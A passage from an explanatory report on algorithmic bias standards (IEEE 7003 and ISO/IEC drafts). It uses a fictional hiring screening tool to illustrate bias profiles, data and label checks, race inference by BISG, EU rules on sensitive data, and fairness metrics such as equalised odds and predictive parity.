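| Limits | Proposed boundaries of acceptability (Clause 4) | Justified, testable tolerances, set before evaluation | No further recommendation; maximum error rates appear as an example |
| Approval | Signature and the owner's acceptance, required (Clause 8) | A statement from the stakeholders involved on whether they are satisfied | Procedures and accountability for using documentation received from others |

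IEEE 7003 seems to be less strict about communication with outsiders. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says organisations are "encouraged" to tell end users and regulators about a system's purpose, limitations and acceptable use.

### Setting the limits

ISO/IEC's final draft is stricter about limits than about most other things. An organisation must set its tolerances before it evaluates the system, justify them in the documentation and relate them to the intended use. The criteria must be testable, and any that concern the system's outputs must be quantitative. "We will treat all groups fairly" would therefore fail. An employer could instead state that the tool will miss no more than 10% of qualified applicants in any group, and even a limit of 40% would pass if the employer gave a reason for it.

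These tolerances apply to "functional correctness", the degree to which a system gives correct results with the precision needed. For the screening tool, a correct result presumably means advancing qualified applicants and holding back unqualified ones. This differs from having similar selection rates, because a tool could make few mistakes about anybody and still advance one group far more often. Read literally, the clause does not require the employer to set a minimum impact ratio. But if the tool turns out to be less correct for some groups than for others, the employer must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference.

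The rule about timing is also easier to satisfy than it looks. If the software company has already tested the tool and shows the employer the results during the sale, the employer can choose limits that it knows the tool will probably meet and truthfully record that it set them before its own evaluation. An honest employer would also record in the profile that it had seen the supplier's results.

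### Why IEEE 7003 contains no pass mark

IEEE 7003 leaves the choice of metrics, thresholds and mitigation methods to the organisation, on the grounds that context determines which bias is unwanted.

There are good reasons for this. The systems Koene and his co-authors had in mind included search engines, personalised marketing and security cameras that detect suspicious behaviour. A minimum impact ratio makes much more sense for a tool that selects people for interviews than for a camera, where being picked out is the harm and the main worry is how often the system wrongly suspects people. Even for a single tool, one number can mislead, as the employer's overall ratio of 0.68 did.

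A fixed number can also end the inquiry too early. The 2018 paper set out plans for background sections on law, psychology and culture so that designers would go beyond a "tick-box" exercise. It also proposed listing types of solution with links to current research, because the best solution depended on the context and the research was still developing. When the IEEE P7003 Working Group revised the project's official scope in November 2022, it favoured leaving even "bias" undefined in the scope to avoid constraining how people could use the standard.

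One objection is that an organisation can set its own pass mark. If two employers use the same tool and both get a ratio of 0.68, an employer that set a minimum of 0.80 has to record a failure, while one that set 0.60, and gave a reason that its managing director accepted, records a pass. Both may have followed the standard, but if they publish only whether they passed, the employer with the lower minimum looks better.

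The working group anticipated this question in its January 2022 minutes, where it asked whether the draft was really about bias within thresholds that organisations would have to define and then adhere to. Holding organisations to limits they set themselves has some value. A manager has to put their name to the 0.60 limit and the argument for it, and a court or regulator may later read both. But this works only if somebody outside the organisation can see the profile, or if the managers expect that somebody will. A rejected applicant who receives neither the limit nor the result gains little from the employer having written them down.

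Leaving the minimum to the law is reasonable where the law sets a number, such as the four-fifths mark in the US guidelines on employee selection, and protects the group in question. It is harder to defend for casual workers, whose only limit may be the one their employer sets. The standard could also have offered a default figure and required organisations to explain any departure from it. This would have kept most of the flexibility and made a limit of 0.60 harder to adopt without scrutiny, but the committee would have had to agree on defaults for very different kinds of system.

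### From the 2018 draft to the published standard

The original plan was more ambitious. The 2018 paper listed benchmarking procedures and a taxonomy of algorithmic bias among the standard's elements, along with an annex of use cases. The use cases included a chatbot that hostile users had corrupted and an algorithm for judging beauty contests that appeared to favour lighter skin. Koene and his co-authors expected the process to take about three years at most, but it took seven, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*.

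The taxonomy caused the most trouble. By July 2021 the draft contained two versions of it, and members disagreed about what a taxonomy was for. The original drafters had meant to classify types of bias across a system, while others wanted a structured glossary of the standard's terms. Some members pointed out that other standards already listed types of bias. For example, ISO/IEC's 2021 technical report defines 23 (Smith, *Operationalising AI bias standards*, 2023).

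Participation had also fallen. The working group had 78 participants in early 2018, but the IEEE P7003 Working Group's *Meeting Notes* (2021) for October list eight people present, too few for a valid vote. Those members discussed keeping the older material as background on the causes of bias. They reasoned that turning a problem into something an algorithm can process inevitably introduces some bias, and that users of the standard would benefit from understanding why. The IEEE P7003 Working Group's *Meeting Agenda* (2021) for November records that the group voted to make the older work an informative section, which explains but imposes no requirements, to remove the word "taxonomy" from its title and to set the formal taxonomy aside. In October 2022 members were still considering a table of bias types, but found it "tricky to be exhaustive" and thought that references to outside sources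 might do instead.

The AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue of AI standards, reproduces an earlier scope for the standard that includes "benchmarking procedures and criteria for the selection of validation data sets". IEEE approved the current project authorisation in September 2023, and its description of the published standard keeps the criteria for validation data but omits the benchmarking procedures. IEEE's rules prohibit a working group from going beyond its authorised scope but do not require it to cover everything in that scope.

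The benchmarking procedure might not have included a pass mark, but it would have given organisations a common way to produce their figures. Without one, two companies can follow IEEE 7003, measure different things on different data and report results that a buyer cannot compare.

The wording of the aims also changed. In 2018 the target was "unintended, unjustified and inappropriate" differences in how a system affected people. Bias was unjustified if nobody had given an operational reason for the criteria behind it, and inappropriate if it was legally or morally unacceptable in its social context. The published purpose uses only the word "unwanted". The older definitions were useful because they separated two tests, and a criterion could pass one and fail the other. The employer could give an operational reason for preferring unbroken employment, so the bias would not be unjustified, but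 the effect on carers could still be inappropriate.

When the standard was published, Koene predicted that it would provide the accountability needed to show that algorithms are free of negative bias against protected groups. The standard's stated purpose is more modest and realistic, which is to let organisations show that they used best practices to avoid unwanted effects.

### A bias profile for the screening tool

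Suppose the employer had started a profile before it counted any results. A short first version might look like this:

| Entry | Version 1, signed on 2 March |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To choose which applications recruiters read for two jobs. Not for pay, promotion or dismissal. |
| Operating conditions | About 1,000 applications a round, written in English, many by non-native speakers. |
| Influencing stakeholders | The software company, the head of recruitment, recruiters and the legal team. |
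| Impacted stakeholders | Applicants, recruiters and the past candidates whose records trained the tool. |
| At-risk groups | Women; applicants aged 50 or over; disabled applicants; group B, whose members the employer has seldom hired; carers returning to work; casual workers. |
| Overlapping groups | Women aged 50 or over; carers in group B. |
| Criteria and reasons | Relevant qualifications and skills, because the work requires them. Unbroken employment is excluded, because the employer has no evidence that it predicts good work. |
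| Limit on selection rates | An impact ratio of at least 0.80 for each group, overall and within each job. The figure comes from the US guidelines. |
| Limit on errors | The tool may miss no more than 10% of qualified applicants in any group. Recruiters missed about that many when they read everything themselves. |
| Disabled applicants | The employer answers every request for an adjustment before the tool scores the application. Too few applicants disclose a disability for a ratio to be reliable. |
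| If the tool breaches a limit | The employer stops using it for the job concerned until it has explained the gap. |
| Approval | Signed by the head of recruitment; accepted by the managing director. |

Some of these entries are debatable. Setting the limit at 10%, for example, means accepting the recruiters' old performance as good enough, though they may have been biased too. But the profile gives the reasoning as well as the number, so critics can challenge that reasoning.

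Now suppose the team had listed women and older applicants but had forgotten the overlap between them. Of the 1,000 applicants, the tool advances the same 436 as before, who divide by sex and age as follows:

| | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 50 | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Women under 50 | 300 | 148 | 49% |
| Men aged 50 or over | 200 | 108 | 54% |
| Women aged 50 or over | 200 | 60 | 30% |

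The profile would show an impact ratio of 0.91 for women and 0.94 for older applicants, both well above the limit. Older women, however, advanced at only 0.56 times the rate of older men. Every entry in the profile would be accurate, but there would be no row for older women. A reviewer could find the omission by checking that every group among the impacted stakeholders, and every plausible overlap between groups, has a limit and a result. Even that check could miss a group that nobody had thought of at any stage. Recording who drew up the list and whom they consulted helps readers judge which groups it may have left out.

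The other common failure is changing the limit after seeing the result. The employer tests the tool on 16 March and finds the overall ratio of 0.68 for group B. On 20 March someone changes the limit from 0.80 to 0.65 and adds that the two jobs attract different applicants. If the profile is a spreadsheet that anyone can overwrite, the original limit is lost and the tool seems to have passed a test that the employer set in advance. A reader can see that the limit changed four days after the result if each entry keeps its date and earlier versions. ISO/IEC's final draft requires a tolerance to be set before the evaluation, so the new limit could not count for that round.

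The explanation is correct, and an overall ratio may be the wrong thing to limit. The employer should leave the March result as a breach and record what its investigation found. It can then propose a limit that applies only within each job, and have the head of recruitment and the managing director approve it before the next round. It would also have to explain what it was doing about the reasons group B applied mostly for the job with fewer openings, since the new limit would no longer draw attention to them.

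## Examining the data and identifying groups

Once the employer has set its limits, it can examine the data behind the screening tool. A machine-learning system learns from past cases. Each case has features, which are the facts the system sees about a person, and a label, which is the answer it should learn to give. Suppose the software company trained the tool on 2,000 of the employer's past candidates, and labelled a candidate "suitable" if a manager had hired them and rated them well a year later. Bias could have entered through the choice of candidates, the features, the managers' decisions or the way the company processed the records before training.

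### People, labels, features and preprocessing

Clause 7 of IEEE 7003 covers data. IEEE says the standard includes criteria for choosing validation datasets, which developers use to check a system. A poorly chosen dataset can hide a fault. If one group hardly appears in the data, the system can make many mistakes about that group and still get a good overall score. The bias profile should include the choice of dataset and the reasons for it.

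The final draft of ISO/IEC's specification on unwanted bias requires an organisation to document where its data came from, how it selected and collected the records, and how it labelled them. This history comes first because measuring unwanted bias directly is "not usually tractable". The organisation must then carry out static testing for each at-risk group, examining the data without running the system. The tests must show whether the data is balanced, diverse and representative of the people the system will be used on, and whether missing or corrupted entries are spread evenly across groups.

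The final draft treats the balance of labels within each group, as well as the group's share of the data, as part of representativeness. Suppose group B supplied 800 of the 2,000 past candidates, the same 40% share as among today's applicants. If only 40 of them are labelled "suitable", against 240 of the 1,200 in group A, the tool has very few examples of success in group B to learn from. The draft also states that these checks cannot be exhaustive, because they depend on what the evaluator knows.

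The labels also need checking. ISO/IEC warn against assuming that labels assigned by hand are of high quality, and recommend adding cases with known answers, checking samples and comparing different people's labels for the same record. Labels that agree can still be wrong, for example if two managers both mark down people who have taken career breaks.

A developer must also document why it chose its input features. Where it has identified a risk of unwanted bias, it must consider whether any of them are proxies for a demographic category. The final draft gives no method for measuring this, but *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* does. It trains a second model to predict the protected characteristic from the other features. For sex, the score is the chance that this model, shown one woman and one man, correctly picks out the woman, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means the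 model is always right. With the sex column removed, a popular dataset on Americans' incomes scored 0.93, and a set of chest X-rays scored above 0.99.

A developer cannot tell from a high score alone which features to remove. A nursing qualification, for example, may be correlated with applicants' sex and still be essential for the job. The final draft suggests analysing such features before discarding them.

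Preprocessing can make a representative dataset less representative. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 past candidates were carers returning to work, and the software company dropped every record with an unexplained gap in its dates. If that removed 90 of the carers and 90 of the other 1,800 candidates, the carers' share would fall from 10% to 6%. A check of the original file would miss this. Filling the gaps with estimates would keep the carers in, but the tool would then learn from invented work histories. The final draft recommends testing the automated steps as well as the data that goes into them.

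### What suppliers have to disclose

Suppose the software company also bought labelled applications from a data vendor because it had too few successful candidates from group B. Under the final draft, the company must work out whether combining the two sources creates new risks. If most of the successful candidates from group B come from the vendor, and the vendor's files have a different layout, the tool could learn to favour applications with that layout.

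Subject to legal requirements, the vendor must disclose where the data came from, how it processed and labelled the records, its quality policy, and the results of its quality checks, including how often its labellers agreed. The final draft recommends, but does not require, disclosing how the vendor collected the data, where and under what conditions the labellers worked, and their aggregate demographics. This distinction is odd, because a buyer who learns that the labellers agreed 95% of the time would want to know whether they all came from similar backgrounds. Disclosing demographics does raise a privacy problem for small teams, and the draft asks vendors to protect their workers' privacy.

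Like other suppliers, the vendor must justify anything it withholds and name any legal requirement that prevents disclosure. A buyer should write these duties into the contract in case the vendor does not follow the document.

If the supplier still refuses, the employer can ask for test results by group instead of the data, or propose that an independent auditor examine the data in confidence. It can also run the tool on old applications whose outcomes it knows. ISO/IEC recommend that contracts include measures against unwanted bias, particularly where a buyer cannot get full transparency, and require the organisation to document and justify those measures. Useful terms would include a right to test the tool, notice of any change to the training data, and a right to end the contract if the tool breaches a limit. If the supplier accepts none of this, the employer will have little to put in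 its bias profile and has good reason to choose another product.

Testing a system from outside can show that suitable applicants from group B get low scores, but it can rarely show why, whatever the contract terms.

### The healthcare algorithm that predicted costs

For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually good access to a commercial system. They knew its inputs, its outputs and what its developers had trained it to predict, and could track patients' later outcomes. A large US academic hospital used the algorithm to find patients with complex needs and offer them a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The system automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. By industry estimates, US health systems applied tools of this kind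 to about 200 million people a year.

The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims and deliberately excluded race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year, which stood in for medical need.

The researchers compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. If the score reflected need equally well in both groups, patients with the same score would be about equally ill. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern, so differences in diagnosis alone cannot explain the gap.

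The algorithm showed almost no racial bias when judged on cost, the label it was trained to predict. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues pointed to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because less was spent on Black patients who were equally ill, an algorithm that predicted spending accurately would underestimate how ill they were.

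To estimate the damage, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. The Black share of those qualifying automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure relies on hindsight, because the swaps used illnesses that no algorithm would have known about in advance. A fairer guide to what a developer could achieve is their next experiment, in which they trained three new algorithms in the same way and changed only the label:

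| Label | Share of all costs in the top-scoring 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made predictions of total costs less accurate, which matters much more to a hospital that mainly wants to save money than to one that wants to help the sickest patients.

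The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test was lenient because the new label included a prediction of health and the researchers judged it by a measure of health. Still, the manufacturer achieved the reduction with the same patients and inputs.

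### Why a representative dataset would not have helped

Black patients made up about 12% of the records in the study, and the spending figures for them were correct. Adding more Black patients to the training data would only have made the algorithm reproduce the spending gap more precisely. Researchers found the fault when they compared the scores with a second measure of need, separately for each race.

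An assessor following the final draft might have caught it, because the draft's long list includes labels that stand in for something nobody can observe directly. But an organisation has to evaluate the listed items only "where appropriate for the use case". The screening tool has the same weakness, since it uses managers' ratings to stand in for ability. Obermeyer and colleagues note that racial and gender biases affect such ratings. The employer could compare these ratings with something less personal, such as work samples marked without names.

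The experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* suggest that this problem is common. The researchers damaged the training data from seven datasets in controlled ways and left the test data unchanged. They then measured how much better each model recognised positive cases in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. Removing the disadvantaged group from the training data widened this gap significantly in only two of eight comparisons. Wrongly marking a fifth of that group's positive cases as negative widened it significantly in four, and in the income data the gap between men and women grew from 8 percentage points to 21. The harm was generally worst where other features revealed the protected characteristic, because the model could then apply what it had learned from the wrong labels to members of the disadvantaged group.

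When a fifth of the positive labels were wrong, most of the models were slightly fairer to the disadvantaged group if the training data left that group out. Most of those differences were small compared with the variation between runs, so the result is a weak reason to exclude anyone, though a reasonable one to check the labels before collecting more records. The researchers introduced the label errors artificially, and real errors may be less regular. Their result also applies only to training data. An organisation that leaves a group out of its test data cannot see how the system treats that group.

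### Finding out who belongs to which group

The hospital study depended on patients having told the hospital their race. Many organisations have no record of race, and almost none have a complete record of disability or caring responsibilities. The final draft requires an organisation to label its training records with group membership for testing if the group "is identifiable from the available data". ISO/IEC give the example of a credit-scoring system whose developers keep gender out of the model and store it separately to test for bias. It is less clear whether a surname and an address make someone's ethnicity "identifiable".

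An organisation without the information has four main ways to get it:

| Method | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people | Records how people describe themselves; works for any characteristic | Some decline, and they may differ from those who answer |
| Linking official records | Needs no new questionnaire; can cover people who would not reply | Few registers hold the right information; some matches fail; access needs a legal basis |
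| Using a trusted third party | The employer sees only group totals | Somebody still has to supply the data; small groups are hard to report safely |
| Inferring group from name and address | Works on old records without anyone's cooperation | Covers few characteristics, mainly race, ethnicity and sex; makes mistakes that the people concerned cannot correct |

Asking applicants which group they belong to is the most respectful option, but the results can be misleading if some don't answer. Suppose half of group B's 400 applicants state their group, and they are the stronger half. If 84 of these 200 advance, their selection rate is 42%. If the group A applicants who answer advance at their usual rate of 50%, the impact ratio is 0.84, which is above the employer's limit, although the true ratio is 0.68. Disabled applicants have particular reason to worry about who will read their answers. A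 separate form that recruiters never see, with a plain explanation of its purpose, should encourage more people to answer.

Official records avoid this problem where they exist. Florida's voter file records race, but *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) notes that most US states, including California, do not collect it when people register to vote. People who have moved or changed their names are also harder to match to these records, and they may not be a random sample.

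A trusted third party can work with either source. The employer sends it the results under code numbers, and the third party returns the number of people in each group who advanced. If only three applicants for a job belong to a group and none advanced, the total reveals what happened to each of them, so a careful third party would withhold it. For the same reason, it would withhold results for small overlaps between groups, which assessors most easily miss.

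### Inferring race from name and address

The usual method of inference in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). According to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published an assessment of it in 2014, when its own supervisors were using it to check lenders. The formula in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) combines two facts about a person. To keep the arithmetic short, imagine a country with only Black and White residents:

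1. Look up the surname in census tables. Suppose 60% of the people who have it are White and 40% are Black.
2. Look up the area where the person lives. Suppose 1 in every 100,000 White people in the country lives there, and 4 in every 100,000 Black people.
3. Multiply the two figures for each race. This gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black.
4. Divide each result by their sum, 2.2. The person has a 27% probability of being White and a 73% probability of being Black.

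The multiplication is valid only if surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race. That fails if, say, families with a Vietnamese surname cluster in one Asian neighbourhood and not in another. It also fails for many married women. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) points out that when a woman takes her husband's surname, her surname is evidence of his race instead of her own. The resulting error is the product of three quantities: how many women in a group have taken the surname of a husband of another race, how much less often the method classifies them correctly, and how far their outcomes differ from those of other women in the group.

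The error is the product of three factors, so it stays small unless all three are large. For example, suppose 100 of the 1,000 women in a group have such a surname. The method recognises 20% of these 100 women and 80% of the other 900, and the tool advances 50% of the 100 and 30% of the 900. The true selection rate is then 32%, while the rate among the women the method recognises is about 30.5%. A difference of that size would rarely change a conclusion, though the error would be larger in a group with more intermarriage.

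Other errors are more troublesome. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes a competing method, gives BISG's error rate on Florida voters as 15.1%. It also cites Argyle and Barber's finding that BISG often mistakes members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods for White people, and Greenwald and colleagues' finding that such errors distorted measured gaps in small-business loan approvals by up to 43%. A more accurate method would not necessarily remove the distortion, because the distortion depends on which people are misclassified.

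An organisation can also choose whether to label the person in the example as Black, because 73% is more than half, or to count them as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a White one. *ℓBISG* (2026) favours using the probabilities directly, on the grounds that they allow unbiased estimates in settings where fixed labels can introduce bias. However, *Principled Frequentist Estimation* cites a proof that weighting by probability understates a gap whenever the errors in predicted race are related to the outcome. Fixed labels can understate or overstate the gap, depending on the cut-off.

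Statisticians have developed a correction called BIRDiE, which relies on its own assumptions. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested it on voters and found that it overestimated racial gaps in outcomes closely tied to geography, such as living in a richer area. An employer using BIRDiE to assess a tool that rewards short commutes could also overestimate racial gaps.

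European organisations have a more basic difficulty, since BISG needs a table of surnames by race and local figures for each racial group. *ℓBISG* notes that few settings have both. It replaces the surname table with lists of names associated with each group, but still needs data on where the groups live. No version of the method identifies disabled people or carers.

### What mistaken labels do to the impact ratio

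Suppose the employer infers membership of groups A and B, and a fifth of the people labelled as each group really belong to the other. If the mistakes have nothing to do with who advanced, each observed rate is a mixture of the two true rates, 50% and 34%:

Labelled group A: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 34% = 46.8%

Labelled group B: 0.8 × 34% + 0.2 × 50% = 37.2%

With a fifth of the labels wrong, the impact ratio rises from 0.68 to about 0.79, just below the employer's minimum of 0.80. If a quarter were wrong, the ratio would be 0.83 and the tool would pass. An employer that wanted a pass would therefore have an incentive to use an inaccurate labelling method.

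If the employer knows the error rate, it can correct for the effect. Mixing shrinks the gap to 60% of its true size, so an observed gap of 9.6 percentage points implies a true gap of 16 points.

Other patterns of error exaggerate a gap. Suppose 100 of group B's 400 applicants live in affluent areas, where the method misclassifies them all as group A, and the tool advances 55 of them. It advances 81 of the remaining 300, which keeps the total at 136. The employer would then see 355 of 700 advancing in "group A", or 50.7%, and 81 of 300 in "group B", or 27%. The ratio falls to 0.53. Correcting the figures on the assumption that the errors were unrelated to selection would lower it further, to 0.49.

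The employer can't tell from the inferred labels alone which of these situations applies. It could ask a sample of applicants to state their group and compare their answers with the labels, separately for those who advanced and those who did not. In the EU, it would need a legal basis for holding the answers.

### When EU law allows sensitive data

EU data protection law generally prohibits organisations from processing special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and religion, unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not special categories, so only the ordinary data protection rules cover them. Inferring ethnicity is unlikely to avoid the prohibition, because a guess attached to a named applicant would probably count as special category data too.

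The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act, creating an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The earlier version, Article 10(5), covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new one also covers deployers, as well as providers of other AI systems and models, because their systems and actions can cause bias too. The fictional employer can therefore rely on the exception directly instead of leaving the work to the software company. The exception already applies, so that organisations can prepare before the high-risk duties begin.

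It applies only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. The first condition, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* sets it out, is that other data, including synthetic data, would not do the job effectively. The regulation's preamble says that the limits and safeguards of Article 10(5) continue to apply. Under those, the organisation must:

- restrict reuse of the data and protect it with up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes;
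- control and document who has access;
- keep the data from other parties;
- delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- record why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The employer could probably meet the first condition, because synthetic applicants generated from records without ethnicity cannot show how the tool treats real ethnic groups. It would be harder to show that the employer needed data on every applicant, since a sample might be enough. The ban on sharing also complicates the use of a trusted third party, and the employer would need legal advice on whether an outside body working on its behalf counts as another party. Once the individual records are deleted, nobody can check the results for older women in group B, so the employer should first calculate results for such overlapping groups and keep the totals.

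The privacy objections extend beyond security. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) discusses the earlier provision in terms of a clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law. The law protects information about ethnicity, religion and health because others can use it to discriminate, and a file compiled to test for discrimination could be used in the same way if it leaked or a later manager found another use for it. Job applicants may not feel free to refuse an employer's request for this information. If somebody infers their ethnicity instead, they do not know about it and have no chance to correct it.

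The usual reply is that an organisation cannot correct a bias it has not measured. The healthcare algorithm supports this. Excluding race did not protect patients from its effects, and the researchers could demonstrate the harm only because the hospital held patients' own answers about their race. A reviewer without that data might have questioned the use of cost as the label, but could not have shown how many Black patients were missing out or whether the new label helped them. The reply is much weaker when an organisation collects the data but does not act on what it finds, because applicants have then taken on the risk without benefiting.

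## Choosing and calculating measures of fairness

Once the employer has examined its data and identified the groups, it can test the screening tool. Clause 9.2 of IEEE 7003 sets out the order of the steps. The organisation chooses the scenarios and subgroups to test, then chooses and justifies a metric (a way of measuring differences between groups). It writes the rules for interpreting the result before it runs the test, then records the outputs and compares them with its business requirements. As with limits, an employer that chose its metric after seeing the results could pick one that made the tool look fair.

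### Preparing the test

The employer uses its two jobs, separately and together, as scenarios and takes its subgroups from the bias profile. ISO/IEC's final draft on unwanted bias also requires tests with extreme inputs for each at-risk group, such as a casual worker's application that lists thirty short contracts. The test data must be separate from the training data. The organisation must test the whole system as well as the model, because a screen that shows recruiters the highest scores first could add a bias that the scores don't have.

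So far the employer knows whom the tool advanced, but not who was suitable. Suppose two experienced recruiters read all 1,000 applications without seeing names or scores, and judge 300 of the 600 applicants in group A and 120 of the 400 in group B to be suitable. Setting their judgements against the tool's decisions gives a table of right and wrong answers, which statisticians call a confusion matrix:

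| | Suitable, advanced | Suitable, rejected | Unsuitable, advanced | Unsuitable, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 270 | 30 | 30 | 270 |
| Group B | 108 | 12 | 28 | 252 |

In both groups, the tool advances 90% of suitable applicants and 10% of unsuitable ones. It just meets the employer's limit on errors, which allows it to miss 10% of suitable applicants in any group. But it breaches the limit on selection rates, because the ratio between the two groups' rates is 0.68.

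The ISO/IEC technical report (2021) gives formulas for four metrics that an assessor can calculate from such a table: demographic parity, equality of opportunity, equalised odds and predictive equality. It names two others, minimax fairness and Pareto fairness, without defining them. Its chapter on metrics has no entry for predictive parity, calibration, individual fairness or counterfactual fairness, which are all common in research. The final draft refers readers to this chapter for "appropriate metrics" and requires them to document why they chose their metrics. The 2021 report also suggests setting a "delta" before testing, which is the largest difference between groups that the organisation will allow, but it gives no figure for this.

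### Measures that compare groups

In the formulas below, P(advanced | suitable, A) means the proportion of suitable applicants in group A who advance. The upright bar means "given".

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(advanced | A) = P(advanced | B)

The tool advances 50% of applicants from group A and 34% from group B, so it fails this measure, which protects equal access to an opportunity. The measure needs only each person's group and the decision, so it is useful when nobody trusts the available judgements of who is suitable. According to Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to a free software toolkit, using it assumes either that the data misrepresents the world or that the data is accurate but the world it describes is unjust. If neither is true, equal rates can require advancing unsuitable people. To match group A's rate, the tool would have to advance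 200 applicants from group B, at least 80 of them unsuitable.

Equal rates can also hide unequal treatment. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so the effects cancel out. For example, a tool might give women extra credit for qualifications but mark them down for career breaks. Women's overall rate would match men's, but carers returning to work would be disadvantaged. Ferrara proposes training a second model to predict people's group from the explanations of the first model's decisions. If it predicts better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently.

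Equal opportunity, which ISO/IEC call equality of opportunity, considers only suitable people:

P(advanced | suitable, A) = P(advanced | suitable, B)

Both sides are 90%, so the measure is met. It protects suitable people from being overlooked, but it needs a reliable judgement of everyone's suitability, including the people the tool rejected. Most employers never find out how a rejected applicant would have done. The measure is misleading when that judgement shares the tool's bias. If the recruiters had wrongly judged another 30 suitable carers in group B to be unsuitable, and the tool had rejected them all, the true figure for group B would be 108 of 150, or 72%, but the measured figure would still be 90%.

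Equalised odds adds a second condition, for unsuitable people:

P(advanced | unsuitable, A) = P(advanced | unsuitable, B)

The false positive rate is 10% for both groups, so equalised odds holds too. ISO/IEC call equal false positive rates alone predictive equality. This measure matters most where being selected harms people, as with security cameras. It needs the same data as equal opportunity and has the same weakness. An organisation can also satisfy equalised odds by making the system worse for the group it served better, which helps nobody. Using minimax fairness avoids this, because it means looking for the model with the lowest error for its worst-served group. A model is Pareto fair if no alternative would reduce one group's errors without increasing another's.

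Predictive parity starts from the people the tool advanced and asks how many were suitable:

P(suitable | advanced, A) = P(suitable | advanced, B)

Predictive parity requires the same proportion of advanced applicants to be suitable in each group. The tool fails this test because 270 of the 300 applicants it advanced from group A were suitable (90%), compared with 108 of 136 from group B (about 79%). Predictive parity protects whoever relies on the decision. It also indirectly protects suitable applicants in group B, because recruiters who keep meeting unsuitable candidates from that group may start to discount the others. An employer can check it without knowing anything about rejected applicants, which makes it easy to use but means it doesn't count suitable people who were rejected. If the tool advanced only 60 people from group B, 54 of them suitable, predictive parity would hold at 90%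 even though the tool missed 66 of the group's 120 suitable applicants.

Calibration applies the same idea to scores instead of decisions. If the score is meant as a probability of being suitable, then for every score s:

P(suitable | score s, A) = P(suitable | score s, B) = s

A score is calibrated if, of every 100 applicants who score 70%, about 70 are suitable, whichever group they belong to. This protects people from a score that means different things for different groups. Obermeyer and colleagues did a similar check when they compared how ill Black and White patients with the same score were. Checking calibration requires reliable outcomes for many people at every level of the score. A calibrated score can still be useless. If 30% of applicants in group B are suitable, a tool that gave everyone in the group a score of 30% would be perfectly calibrated for that group, but it would not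 help recruiters find the suitable applicants.

### Measures that compare individuals

Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues set it out in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). In a simple version for scores, any two people x and y must satisfy:

|score(x) − score(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Here d measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand. The rule protects an applicant who scores far below someone equally qualified, and an assessor can check it without knowing anyone's ethnicity. But agreeing on d is difficult. If d counts a two-year career break as a large difference, the tool can mark down carers returning to work and still be individually fair.

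Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that a person would have had the same chance of advancing with a different protected characteristic. For a particular woman, the condition is:

P(advanced if a woman | her record) = P(advanced if a man | her record)

Changing "Mrs" to "Mr" on a woman's application would not show whether the tool would have treated her the same had she been a man, because as a man she might never have taken a career break. The assessor needs a causal model, a diagram with equations showing how sex affects careers and how careers affect applications. This approach protects people from the indirect effects of a characteristic as well as the direct ones. But experts can draw different models that fit the same data and disagree about whether the tool passes. The employer will probably find the exercise more useful for questioning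 its criteria than for producing a figure.

### Why the measures conflict

The screening tool satisfies equalised odds but fails predictive parity because a larger share of group A is suitable. The suitable share of a group is its base rate, p. The true positive rate (TPR) is the proportion of suitable people who advance, the false positive rate (FPR) is the proportion of unsuitable people who advance, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the proportion of advanced people who are suitable.

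Suitable people who advance make up p × TPR of the group, and unsuitable people who advance make up (1 − p) × FPR. Therefore:

PPV = (p × TPR) ÷ (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Solving this for FPR gives the identity that Alexandra Chouldechova published in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017):

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

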